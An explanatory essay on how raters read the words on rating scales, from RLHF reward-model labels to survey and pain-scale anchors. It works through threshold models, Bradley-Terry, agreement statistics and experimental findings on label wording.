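# How Raters Read the Labels on Rating Scales, and What This Does to Reward Models

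## Rating scales in human feedback and the words attached to them

A rating scale is an ordered set of options for recording a judgement, such as one to five stars for a hotel, 0 to 10 for the pain in a knee, or "poor" to "excellent" for an essay. Companies that build language models use rating scales to learn which of a model's responses people find good. They pay raters to read responses and fill in a form, then use the completed forms to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts a score for any response. These scores guide further training of the language model. Most of the forms have words beside the numbers. Raters have little else to help them decide what counts as a 4, and they do not all understand the words in the same way.

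### From one judgement to a trained reward model

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied this procedure to general instructions. Developers now combine RLHF with training in which a program checks the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and coding. Human judgement still matters where no such check exists, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the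 example of writing an engaging story.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one case from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The models are asked whether they know who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

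Before marking the form, a rater has some impression of how good each response is. This impression is the response's latent quality for that rater, and nobody else can observe it. The dataset contains only the prompt, the response the rater preferred, and the one the rater rejected. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of an existing language model with a small component that outputs one number. They then train the model until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

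Training a reward model takes many human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had raters rank four to nine responses to each. Ranking saves effort because a ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No rater takes part in this last stage, so raters' habits in filling in the form can affect the language model only through the reward model, and nobody corrects them along the way.

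### Three ways to record a judgement

In an absolute rating, the rater scores one response on its own. Lambert gives a five-point scale on which 1 means "very poor: incorrect or unhelpful", 3 means "okay: acceptable, but nothing special", and 5 means "excellent: correct, clear, and notably helpful". A rater might give the Ramaphosa answer a 5 and the Zuma answer a 1. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of absolute ratings from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Raters scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because an initial analysis suggested that this gave better calibrated scores.

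A forced choice has no scores at all. The rater sees both answers and picks one, here the answer that names Ramaphosa.

In a comparison with a strength label, raters also mark how much better the chosen response is. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference chose among six options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" through "slightly better" in either direction to "Response 2 is much better than Response 1". They had a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid, but none for a tie. If the Zuma answer were Response 1, a rater would probably mark Response 2 as much better.

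Many projects collect more than one form of feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform on which raters first score each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the responses side by side. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA language model whose developers combined helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 with a comparison score from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first response is far superior. They used both to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model whose developers reused much of this recipe.

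Comparisons and scores both have drawbacks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain comparison may hide how strong the preference is, while scores are easy to aggregate but "calibration differs across annotators". *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that forced choices between clips of similar quality push raters into subjective tie-breaking, and that scales with several levels could add noise at the boundaries between levels. A forced choice removes the words on the scale points, but raters must still interpret the word that names the criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

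### Anchors and endpoints

An anchor is a word, phrase or example attached to a point on a rating scale to explain its meaning. An endpoint is the lowest or highest point of the scale, together with its anchor. Every point on Lambert's five-point scale has an anchor, from "very poor" at the lowest to "excellent" at the highest. Other scales have anchors only at the endpoints. On a slider from 0 to 100 with "terrible" on the left and "perfect" on the right, the rater has to work out what the 99 points in between mean.

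Psychologists use the term "anchoring effect" for the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. A rater who has just seen another person's score of 90 may give a higher score than one who has just seen a 20, even if the earlier score was for a different response. This effect would occur even on a scale with no words, so it is separate from the problem with a rating scale's anchors, which concerns what the words mean.

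Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score the same response on a five-point scale and think equally well of it. Ana gives it a 5 because she takes "excellent" to mean correct, clear and very useful. Ben gives it a 4 because he reserves 5 for perfection. The dataset now shows a one-point disagreement, although they agree about the response. Raters can also give the same score while holding different opinions, which is harder to notice. If both give a response a 4, Ana may be mildly disappointed with it, while Ben may be giving it the highest praise he ever gives. In statistical terms, the raters have different thresholds, the levels of latent quality at which each moves from one scale point to the next.

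### What the numbers on a scale permit

Even with one rater, it is not obvious what arithmetic the scores allow. Measurement theorists distinguish several levels of measurement. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order, so a 5 is better than a 4. On an interval scale, equal steps also stand for equal differences. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 11 is as large as the step from 20 to 21. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios make sense. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and a response rated 4 is not twice as good as one rated 2.

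Ratings of text are at least roughly ordinal, but whether the points are also evenly spaced matters when someone averages them. Suppose two raters who use the scale identically give one response a 3 and a 5, and both give another response a 4. Both responses average 4. If the step from 4 to 5 covers twice as much latent quality as the step from 3 to 4, the points 3, 4 and 5 sit at 0, 1 and 3 units of quality, so the first response averages 1.5 units and the second averages 1. If the step from 3 to 4 is twice as large instead, the points sit at 0, 2 and 3, so the first response still averages 1.5 units but the second averages 2. The ratings are the same in both cases because they don't record the spacing between points.

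Common practice treats the steps on a rating scale as equal. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, so a one-point error is penalised equally anywhere on the scale. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues coded the strength labels as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, averaged the three most similar labels for each pair of responses, and rounded the result. This coding makes the change from "slightly better" for one response to "slightly better" for the other as large as the change from "slightly better" to "much better". Raters may see the two changes as equal, but the coding alone can't show that they do.

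### The Bradley-Terry model

With forced choices there are no scores to average, so developers need a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. In training, the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the model's parameters shift to narrow the gap.

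The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Liu and colleagues note that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by hand, shifting the rewards so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. Wang and colleagues observe in the HelpSteer2 paper that the zero can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe does not show that the poem is better.

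The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often raters choose one over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better they think it is. If two answers differ only by a typo, nearly every attentive rater will choose the clean one, so the fitted gap will be large, even though each of those raters would call the clean answer "slightly better". Strength labels could show how much better raters think a response is, but developers have often discarded them. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic collected comparisons on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training. One way to keep the strength information is to treat the labels as ordered categories with thresholds between them, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* does (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

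### Agreement and test-retest consistency

Agreement is how closely different raters' labels for the same item match, and its simplest measure is a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two people choosing randomly between two options would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If chance agreement is 50%, then 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.226 / 0.5, or about 0.45, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

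Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which suits unordered categories but not a scale. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of four points counts as 16. Here are three raters' scores for four responses.

| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
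|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Carl | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Ana and Ben never give the same score, and their plain kappa is −0.23, worse than chance. Ana and Carl match on three responses out of four, and their plain kappa is 0.69. Weighted kappa compares the average squared difference between two raters' scores with the average expected by chance, which is calculated by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other. For Ana and Ben, the observed average is 1 and the chance average is 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. For Ana and Carl, the chance average is also 3.5, but their one disagreement is by four points, which raises the observed average to 4 and lowers weighted kappa to −0.14 despite the three exact matches.

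The intraclass correlation measures what share of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the responses. For Ana and Ben, the responses account for a variance of 1.67 and the gap between the two raters accounts for the remaining 0.5, so the share is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. Statisticians call this version "absolute agreement". A second version, "consistency", ignores constant gaps between raters and gives Ana and Ben a perfect 1. A study that reports only consistency can make raters look interchangeable when one of them is always a point stricter.

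Reported agreement also depends on which data the researchers removed. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept only the three ratings in closest agreement for each response, and removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped responses on which raters still differed by more than two points. In total, about half of all annotations were removed. The final figure describes only the ratings that were kept, and a new group of raters using the same scale would probably agree less.

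Test-retest consistency, which is how closely one rater's labels for the same item match on two occasions, can be very poor. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They chose their cases from pairs of scores at least 15 points apart, so this example is extreme, but no theory of what the endpoints mean could explain it. The rater may have had no opinion about a greeting.

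If Ben rates the four responses again next month and still reserves 5 for perfection, he will again give them 1, 2, 3 and 4. His test-retest consistency will be perfect, but he will agree with Ana no more than before. Repeating items identifies inconsistent raters but not those who consistently apply their own reading of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about raters who differ over what "helpful" means. To find them, they recommend other tools, such as interviews about how raters understand the criteria and statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in different groups.

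## How a rater turns a judgement into a scale point

Statisticians use a threshold model to describe raters like Ana and Ben, who give different scores to responses they like equally well. In this model, a score depends on the rater's opinion of the response, the rater's thresholds and chance. Statisticians can use the model to calculate how often two raters will disagree. The model also explains why a low score is hard to interpret.

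### The threshold model

Let the real number q be the latent quality of a response for rater j, who scores it on a scale with K points. The rater has K − 1 thresholds, t(j,1) to t(j,K−1) in ascending order, one at each border between neighbouring points, so a five-point scale has four. Impressions vary a little from one occasion to the next, perhaps because the rater is tired or skips a sentence, so the model adds random noise to q. The rater reports 1 if the sum is below t(j,1), 2 if it is between t(j,1) and t(j,2), and so on up to K if it is above the last threshold.

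If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability that rater j gives a score of k or lower is

P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t(j,k) − q) / s))

where s is the size of the noise. The probability of a score of exactly k is the difference between two such values:

P(score = k) = P(score ≤ k) − P(score ≤ k − 1)

Here P(score ≤ 0) is 0 and P(score ≤ K) is 1. This formula is the ordered logit model, which uses the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians usually set s to 1, which only fixes the unit for quality and thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the formula to strength labels, replacing q with the difference between two rewards. They use one set of thresholds for all raters, but Ana and Ben each need their own set.

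Suppose Ana's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Ben reads 5 as "perfect", and his are −1, 0.2, 1.4 and 3. All his thresholds are higher than hers, especially the top one. He therefore gives very good responses a 4 instead of a 5, and gives a 3 to the merely good ones that Ana would score 4. Without noise, they score three responses as follows.

| Latent quality | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3 | 2 |
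| 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 4 |

Ana and Ben rank these responses in the same order but never give the same response the same score. They would agree on some other responses. Between −1.5 and 3 on the quality scale, their scores match over only a fifth of the range, and Ben's score is one point lower over the rest.

Noise makes this pattern less consistent. With s at 0.25, Ana gives the response at 0.8 a 4 about 71% of the time, a 3 about 23% of the time and a 5 about 6% of the time. Ben gives it a 3 about 83% of the time, and otherwise a 2 or a 4. If they score it independently, they match about 25% of the time. Ana would match her own earlier score about 56% of the time, because the response lies fairly near one of her thresholds.

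The problem is more serious when different people rate different responses. Ana gives a 5 to a response with a latent quality of 1.6, and Ben gives a 4 to a better one, with a latent quality of 1.8. Sorting the dataset by score puts the worse response first. If both raters had scored both responses, each response would have averaged 4.5, which hides the small difference in quality but doesn't reverse it.

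### Severity, stretching and the use of endpoints

Raters who read the anchors differently produce different patterns of scores. The table starts with Ana's thresholds and changes them in five ways. The scores are for six responses with latent qualities of −1.8, −0.9, −0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8, again without noise.

| Scale use | Thresholds | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 |
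| Severe | −0.7, 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Stretched | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Compressed | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Avoids endpoints | −3, −0.5, 0.5, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Overuses endpoints | −0.7, −0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 |

Severity raises all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount. The severe rater requires 0.8 more quality than Ana does before moving up at any point on the scale, as if every anchor described a better response than it does for Ana. Leniency lowers the thresholds in the same way.

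The rater with the stretched scale may take "very poor" and "excellent" to mean the worst and best answers imaginable, and space the other points evenly between them. This rater gives four of the six responses a 3, so the differences between those four are lost from the data. The rater with the compressed scale has thresholds half as far apart as Ana's, so a modest difference in quality can move a response from 2 to 4.

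Some raters differ from Ana only near the ends of the scale. The endpoint avoider shares her two inner thresholds but saves 1 and 5 for extraordinary cases. The endpoint overuser gives a 1 or 5 to almost any response outside the middle and rarely uses 2 or 4, so the form works much like a three-point scale.

Average scores reveal only one of these habits, severity. The severe rater averages 2.3, while all the others, including Ana, average exactly 3, so a project manager who compares averages to find odd raters would find only the severe one. Real raters also mix these habits. Ben's thresholds average 0.9 higher than Ana's, which makes him more severe, and they are also further apart, especially at the top.

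In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) call a preference for the middle of the scale "centrality" and a pull towards its ends "extremity". They measure both with the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, where a large value means centrality and a small one means extremity. For the table above, the value is 1.3 for Ana, 2.6 for the stretched scale and 2.5 for the endpoint avoider, so this index barely distinguishes a rater who blurs everything in the middle from one who separates the middle well and avoids the ends. Telling those two apart requires inspecting the thresholds themselves.

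Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked for these habits in OpenAI's summarisation data, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. They estimated severity and thresholds with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates rater effects from item quality. Most raters were close to average in severity. Three were consistently lenient, three others tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters also kept markedly to the middle of the scale. Some estimates rest on few ratings, and estimates for the same rater varied with the system that wrote the summaries, so the results are better evidence that raters differ than of how much any one rater differs.

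### Strict scale use or a lower opinion

So far we have assumed that Ana and Ben have the same impression of every response. Suppose instead that Ben has Ana's thresholds but thinks each response is one unit worse than she does. The responses she places at −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 are then at −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8 for him, and he gives them 2, 3 and 4, as before.

The formula contains only the difference t(j,k) − q, so raising all of a rater's thresholds by one unit has the same effect as lowering all of that rater's impressions by one unit. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two different sets of values fit the data equally well. We can't tell whether Ben is strict or unimpressed by collecting more of his scores. Measuring his test-retest consistency doesn't help either, since both kinds of rater can be equally consistent.

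In many datasets, Ben's scores may also be lower because he received worse responses. If Ana and Ben score the same responses and his scores are lower throughout, the difference comes from the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that collecting several ratings per response is not enough by itself. If one group of raters scores one set of responses and another group scores a separate set, nothing links the groups, and a harsh group can't be distinguished from one that received worse responses. In the summarisation data, most raters seldom used the lower part of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have been good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

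Shared items can also reveal some differences of opinion. Thresholds can turn a difference between two responses into a tie, but they can't reverse the order. If Ana repeatedly scores X above Y and Ben repeatedly scores Y above X, no reading of the anchors can explain it, so they must disagree about the responses. The same holds if Ben gives short answers the same scores as Ana but scores long answers two points lower than short ones that she rates equally. Scale use depends on how good a response seems to the rater, whatever its length, so this gap suggests that Ben dislikes long answers.

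Statistical models can allow for such dislikes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) splits the difficulty of getting a given score from a rater into several parts. These include the rater's average severity on each criterion, the rater's own step for each scale point, and a bias for or against each particular subject (the person or thing under assessment). A separate parameter describes how sharply the rater's scores follow quality. The biases towards particular subjects vary around zero, so if Ben thinks less of everything by the same amount, the model counts this as severity. The model can detect opinions that vary from one subject to another, but it still can't distinguish a uniformly low opinion from harsh use of the scale.

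Forced choices have a similar limit, because they show which answer a rater prefers but not how good the rater thinks it is. Ben needs no thresholds to choose between two answers, so if he and Ana always pick the same winners, they rank the answers alike. But a rater who thought every answer was one unit worse would also pick the same winners. This hardly matters for training on choices, which uses only differences in reward, but it matters to a company that wants to know whether its model's answers are good enough to release.

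Researchers need information from outside the scale to tell strictness from a uniformly low opinion. They could ask both raters to list the factual errors they found. If Ana and Ben list the same small error but Ana gives a 5 and Ben a 4, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale. If Ben lists three errors and Ana lists none, they have read the response differently. Scores on many unrelated things also help, because a person who gives low scores to essays, recipes and hotel rooms is unlikely to have the same complaint about all of them.

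Survey researchers often instead divide a sample at random, ask both halves the same question and change only the scale. The halves hold the same opinions on average, so a systematic gap between their answers must come from the scale. This shows what can move the thresholds of a whole group, but it does not identify any one person's thresholds. Changing the scale may also affect how people understand the question, not just how they report their answer.

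### The numbers beside the words

In July 1988, interviewers in West Germany asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Each person saw an 11-rung ladder that ran from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for a randomly chosen half of the sample and −5 to +5 for the other half. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of people who saw the 0 to 10 ladder chose the middle rung or a lower one, compared with 13% of those who saw the −5 to +5 ladder. With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

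The threshold model turns these percentages into distances. If people's views of their own success follow a bell curve, the threshold just above the middle rung is 0.41 standard deviations below the average with the first ladder and 1.13 below with the second. Changing the numbers but not the words therefore lowered the threshold by about 0.7 standard deviations.

Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people give higher ratings on a −5 to +5 scale because they dislike giving themselves a negative number. They had 101 students rate either their own success and childhood happiness or their parents'. Answers were again higher on the −5 to +5 scale than on the 0 to 10 scale, and the shift was about as large for parents, where vanity should matter less. They then showed 22 other students a stranger's answers. Students who read that he had rated his satisfaction with his health at −4 guessed that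 he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, while those who read the equivalent answer, 1 on the 0 to 10 scale, guessed 1.0. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that the numbers change the meaning of the label at the low end. "Not at all successful" means an absence of success when it appears beside a 0, but failure when it appears beside a −5. Raters see fewer lives as failures than as lacking success, so they choose the low points less often on the −5 to +5 scale.

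Signed numbers can also lower answers. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) analysed a 2015 survey of more than 3,000 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Respondents judged the impact of climate change on a scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", again randomly numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. When asked about the impact on people in the world, 71% chose a point below the middle on the 0 to 10 scale and 82% did so on the −5 to +5 scale. Across the five questions, the signed numbers lowered answers by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

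One explanation for both results is that signed numbers mark the middle as neutral, so people who feel their life has gone well answer above it, and people who expect harm from climate change answer below it. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone with a mildly bad opinion may not notice that a 6 counts as favourable. Other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues, cited by Bottoni and Aizpurua, people compared television adverts with programmes. The anchors, "much more" and "much less", were plainly two-sided, yet negative numbers still pushed answers upwards.

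*The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes another experiment by the same group, which varied the words as well as the numbers. The top anchor was "given much more power", and the bottom one was either "given much less power" or "not given any more power". With "much less", the share of people choosing the midpoint was about 10 percentage points higher and the share choosing the lowest endpoint was about 6 points lower, whichever numbers the scale used. Otherwise the distributions were nearly identical, so the numbers had little effect in this case.

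The numbers on a scale can affect answers even when none of them are negative. Bottoni and Aizpurua also cite a Pew Research experiment in which renumbering a left-right political scale from 0–6 to 1–7 moved answers away from the midpoint and towards the lower end. Developers of reward models use both 0–4 and 1–5 scales for helpfulness. Both have five points, but the Pew result is a reason not to assume that raters use them the same way.

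### Words on every point or only at the ends

People can read unlabelled points very differently. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) give the example of a four-point scale with only its endpoints labelled, "fully disagree" and "fully agree". The second point could mean "slightly disagree", "disagree" or even "agree". The researchers tested the effect of scale format on 1,207 Dutch-speaking men from a Belgian online panel. They randomly assigned each man one of eight formats, with four, five, six or seven points and labels on every point or only at the ends.

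To measure how people use rating scales, Weijters and colleagues included 21 statements taken from unrelated questionnaires. Hardly any single opinion would lead someone to choose the endpoints on all of them, so frequent endpoint answers mainly reflect a habit. For each person, the researchers compared the number of endpoint answers with the number of other answers. Labelling every point with words made endpoint answers less common, as if the outer thresholds had moved outwards, and made people agree with more statements. Adding a midpoint also reduced endpoint answers, as did adding more points. The scale's format explained about 15% of the variation in endpoint use and 11% in the tendency to agree.

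The survey also contained pairs of opposite statements, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". Fewer people agreed with both statements or disagreed with both when every scale point had a verbal label. On two questions about interest in a product, the share who agreed ranged from 22.6% to 60.6% across formats. Differences between the two questions may explain part of that range, but it is wide enough that a finding that "most people agreed" could depend on the format.

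Full labelling therefore seems to make people more consistent, but in a second experiment it made their answers less informative. Weijters and colleagues asked 226 British respondents for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would do various things in the next two weeks, such as go shopping or attend a concert. Later the respondents rated how much they liked each activity on a five-point scale, with labels on every point or only at the ends. For all nine activities in the analysis, ratings from the endpoint-only form predicted the stated chances better. Nobody observed what the respondents actually did, and Weijters and colleagues call the result preliminary. Even so, it is a reason not to judge a form by consistency alone.

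The layout of a form can also affect ratings. In *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*, Weijters, Millet and Cabooter found across four experiments that people generally answered more extremely when the options ran down the page than when they ran across it. They attribute this partly to the greater distance between the endpoints of a horizontal scale.

### Familiar and unfamiliar endpoint words

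If raters went only by what the labels mean, they should need a more extreme opinion to choose an endpoint with a stronger label, so fewer people should choose "completely agree" than "strongly agree". In *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013) compared this idea with another, that people choose an endpoint more readily when its wording is common in everyday speech.

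An experiment in Dutch tested whether raters choose an endpoint less often when its label is more intense, or more often when its label is more familiar. On a scale from 0 to 10, a panel rated "volledig eens" (completely agree) 9.6 for intensity and "sterk eens" (strongly agree) 7.9. The more intense phrase was also much more familiar, at 8.6 against 3.6, so the two explanations made opposite predictions. In the main experiment, 218 people answered 16 unrelated items on a five-point scale. Those with the "completely" endpoints chose an endpoint 4.4 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for those with the "strongly" endpoints. This contradicts the explanation based on meaning alone, which predicted fewer endpoint answers for the more intense label.

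The wording affected how strongly answers were related to age, as well as the number of extreme answers. Agreement with an item about avoiding food high in cholesterol rose by 0.034 points per year of age with the familiar wording and by 0.015 with the unfamiliar one. Although only an adverb had changed, a researcher comparing the two surveys might conclude that age mattered about twice as much in one group.

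The evidence from other languages is weaker. Weijters and colleagues gave 982 English and French speakers in four countries one of six endpoint phrases in their language. Familiar phrases again drew more endpoint answers, and a phrase's intensity had no significant effect, but the regression explained only 14% of the variation. In English-speaking Canada, "completely agree" drew the fewest endpoint answers even though it was the most familiar of the six phrases.

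Weijters and colleagues then analysed a survey of 13,520 people in 17 European regions, where a region was one language in one country. They estimated how familiar each phrase was from the number of web pages containing it. Familiarity accounted for 46% of the differences in endpoint use between regions. German and Dutch respondents both saw literal equivalents of "completely agree", but the German phrase was more common in German than the Dutch phrase was in Dutch. Germans chose an endpoint about 61 times for every 100 times they chose a point next to one, and people in the Netherlands did so about 36 times. The survey did not assign these phrases at random, so Germans and Dutch people may differ in their scale use for other reasons.

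## What patients take "worst pain imaginable" to mean

The top anchor on a pain scale often describes a state that hardly anyone has experienced, unlike "completely agree", which nearly every survey respondent has felt at some time. Doctors can't observe a patient's pain, so they usually ask for a rating on one of two scales. On a numerical rating scale, the patient chooses a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 means "no pain" and 10 means something like "worst pain imaginable". The visual analogue scale is a line, usually 100 mm long, with an anchor at each end and nothing in between. RCEMLearning's *Numerical and Combined Rating Scales* gives a typical instruction, which is to mark the line somewhere between no pain and pain "as bad as it could possibly be". The score is the distance in millimetres from the "no pain" end to the mark.

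A patient rating a sore knee against the "worst pain imaginable" has to picture that pain and then judge how close the knee comes to it. Suppose two patients feel the same pain, with an intensity of 30 in some unobservable unit. For the worst pain, one pictures a broken leg, at 60, and the other pictures being burned alive, at 100. If both divide the range between no pain and their worst pain evenly, the first reports a 5 out of 10 and the second a 3. The ratings differ because the second patient's thresholds are further apart.

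A gap like this can affect treatment. *Communicating and understanding pain* (Collins, Renedo and Marston, 2020) discusses sickle cell disorder, an inherited blood disease that causes episodes of severe pain. British guidelines for the disease count scores from 4 to 7 as moderate pain and scores above 7 as severe, and these categories influence doctors' decisions about pain relief. The patient who reports a 5 would be classed as having moderate pain, and the one who reports a 3 would not.

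### The many wordings of the top anchor

*Studies Comparing Numerical Rating Scales, Verbal Rating Scales, and Visual Analogue Scales* (Hjermstad, Fayers and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 54 studies of pain scales for adults and found 24 different ways of wording the endpoints. "Worst pain imaginable" was the most common top anchor. Others included "unbearable pain", "maximum pain" and "very intense pain". Many people have had very intense pain, so a 10 on a scale that ends there probably requires less pain than a 10 on a scale that ends at "worst pain imaginable". In 14 of the 54 studies, every scale being compared had its own anchors, so a difference between scores on a visual analogue scale and a numerical scale, for example, could have come from the wording of the anchors.

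Studies of children show similar variety. *Chronic Pain Assessments in Children and Adolescents* (Lee, Rashid and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 46 studies and found 16 wordings of the top anchor, from "a lot of pain" to "worst pain imaginable". Eight of the studies did not report their top anchor, so readers can't tell what their highest scores mean.

Hjermstad and colleagues thought the labels probably influence patients' answers, but considered the size and direction of the effect an open question. They still supported a standard wording, "pain as bad as you can imagine", which a meeting of cancer pain experts in Milan had recommended in 2009. Tin, Austria and colleagues could not tell why the experts had chosen this wording or what alternatives they had considered (*Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain?*, 2023).

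Tin and colleagues found only one earlier study that compared top anchors directly. In 1985, Seymour and colleagues had 100 patients with dental pain mark lines that ended in "troublesome", "miserable", "intense", "unbearable" or "worst pain imaginable". Patients tended to place their marks lower when the phrase was more extreme, as one would expect if they attended to its meaning. Seymour and colleagues recommended "worst pain imaginable" because it produced the fewest marks at the very end of the line, 14 for present pain compared with at least 18 for each of the other phrases. A patient whose mark is below the end still has room to report worse pain later. But Tin and colleagues point out that some patients might never call any pain the worst imaginable, so the low number of marks at the end may only show that patients avoid it.

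### How patients read the endpoints

Williams, Davies and Chadury (2000), in *Simple pain rating scales hide complex idiosyncratic meanings*, interviewed 78 people with chronic pain about how they arrived at their ratings. The researchers' endpoint labels seemed to affect how patients used the scales, but when patients spoke freely, they described relabelling some of the points for themselves. Their ratings combined several aspects of pain, with particular weight on whether they could move and function. Williams and colleagues concluded that patients construct a meaning when they rate their pain, rather than match a number to a sensation. If so, two patients could agree on what 10 means and still give different scores, because one is rating how the pain feels and the other how much it limits their activity.

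Collins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some chronic-pain patients took "no pain" to mean their usual level of pain. Others took the maximum to mean their usual pain or their usual worst pain, and some doubted that they could imagine extreme pain at all. A patient who puts usual pain at 0 reports only the flare-ups, so a 2 from this patient may mean more pain than a 4 from someone else. A patient who puts their usual worst pain at 10 cannot report anything worse. Some patients may also read a 5 as the typical pain of some group they have in mind.

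Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues wanted to find out what patients thought the numbers stood for. For *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients* (2020), they asked 149 patients to list events that would hurt less than, as much as or more than their back did at that moment, and to score each one from 0 to 10. In the 797 examples the researchers analysed, patients gave a 10 more often than any other score, including for events as different as "being burned alive", "hitting shin on a bar", childbirth and the loss of a dog. Scores for a muscle cramp ranged from 1 to 10. One patient rated an hour-old paper cut at 7, the same as their back pain, while another rated a burn from a curling iron at 2.

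Some of this variation comes from the events themselves, because one person's cramp may hurt much more than another's. The patients agreed more about events near the ends of the scale, and nearly all who mentioned childbirth gave it a 10. But the scale's upper limit may explain part of this agreement. One patient gave childbirth a 14, and Griffin and colleagues counted every score above 10 as a 10. People who imagine very different amounts of pain will all give a 10 if each amount reaches their own threshold for a 10, so their agreement doesn't show that they interpret the endpoint the same way.

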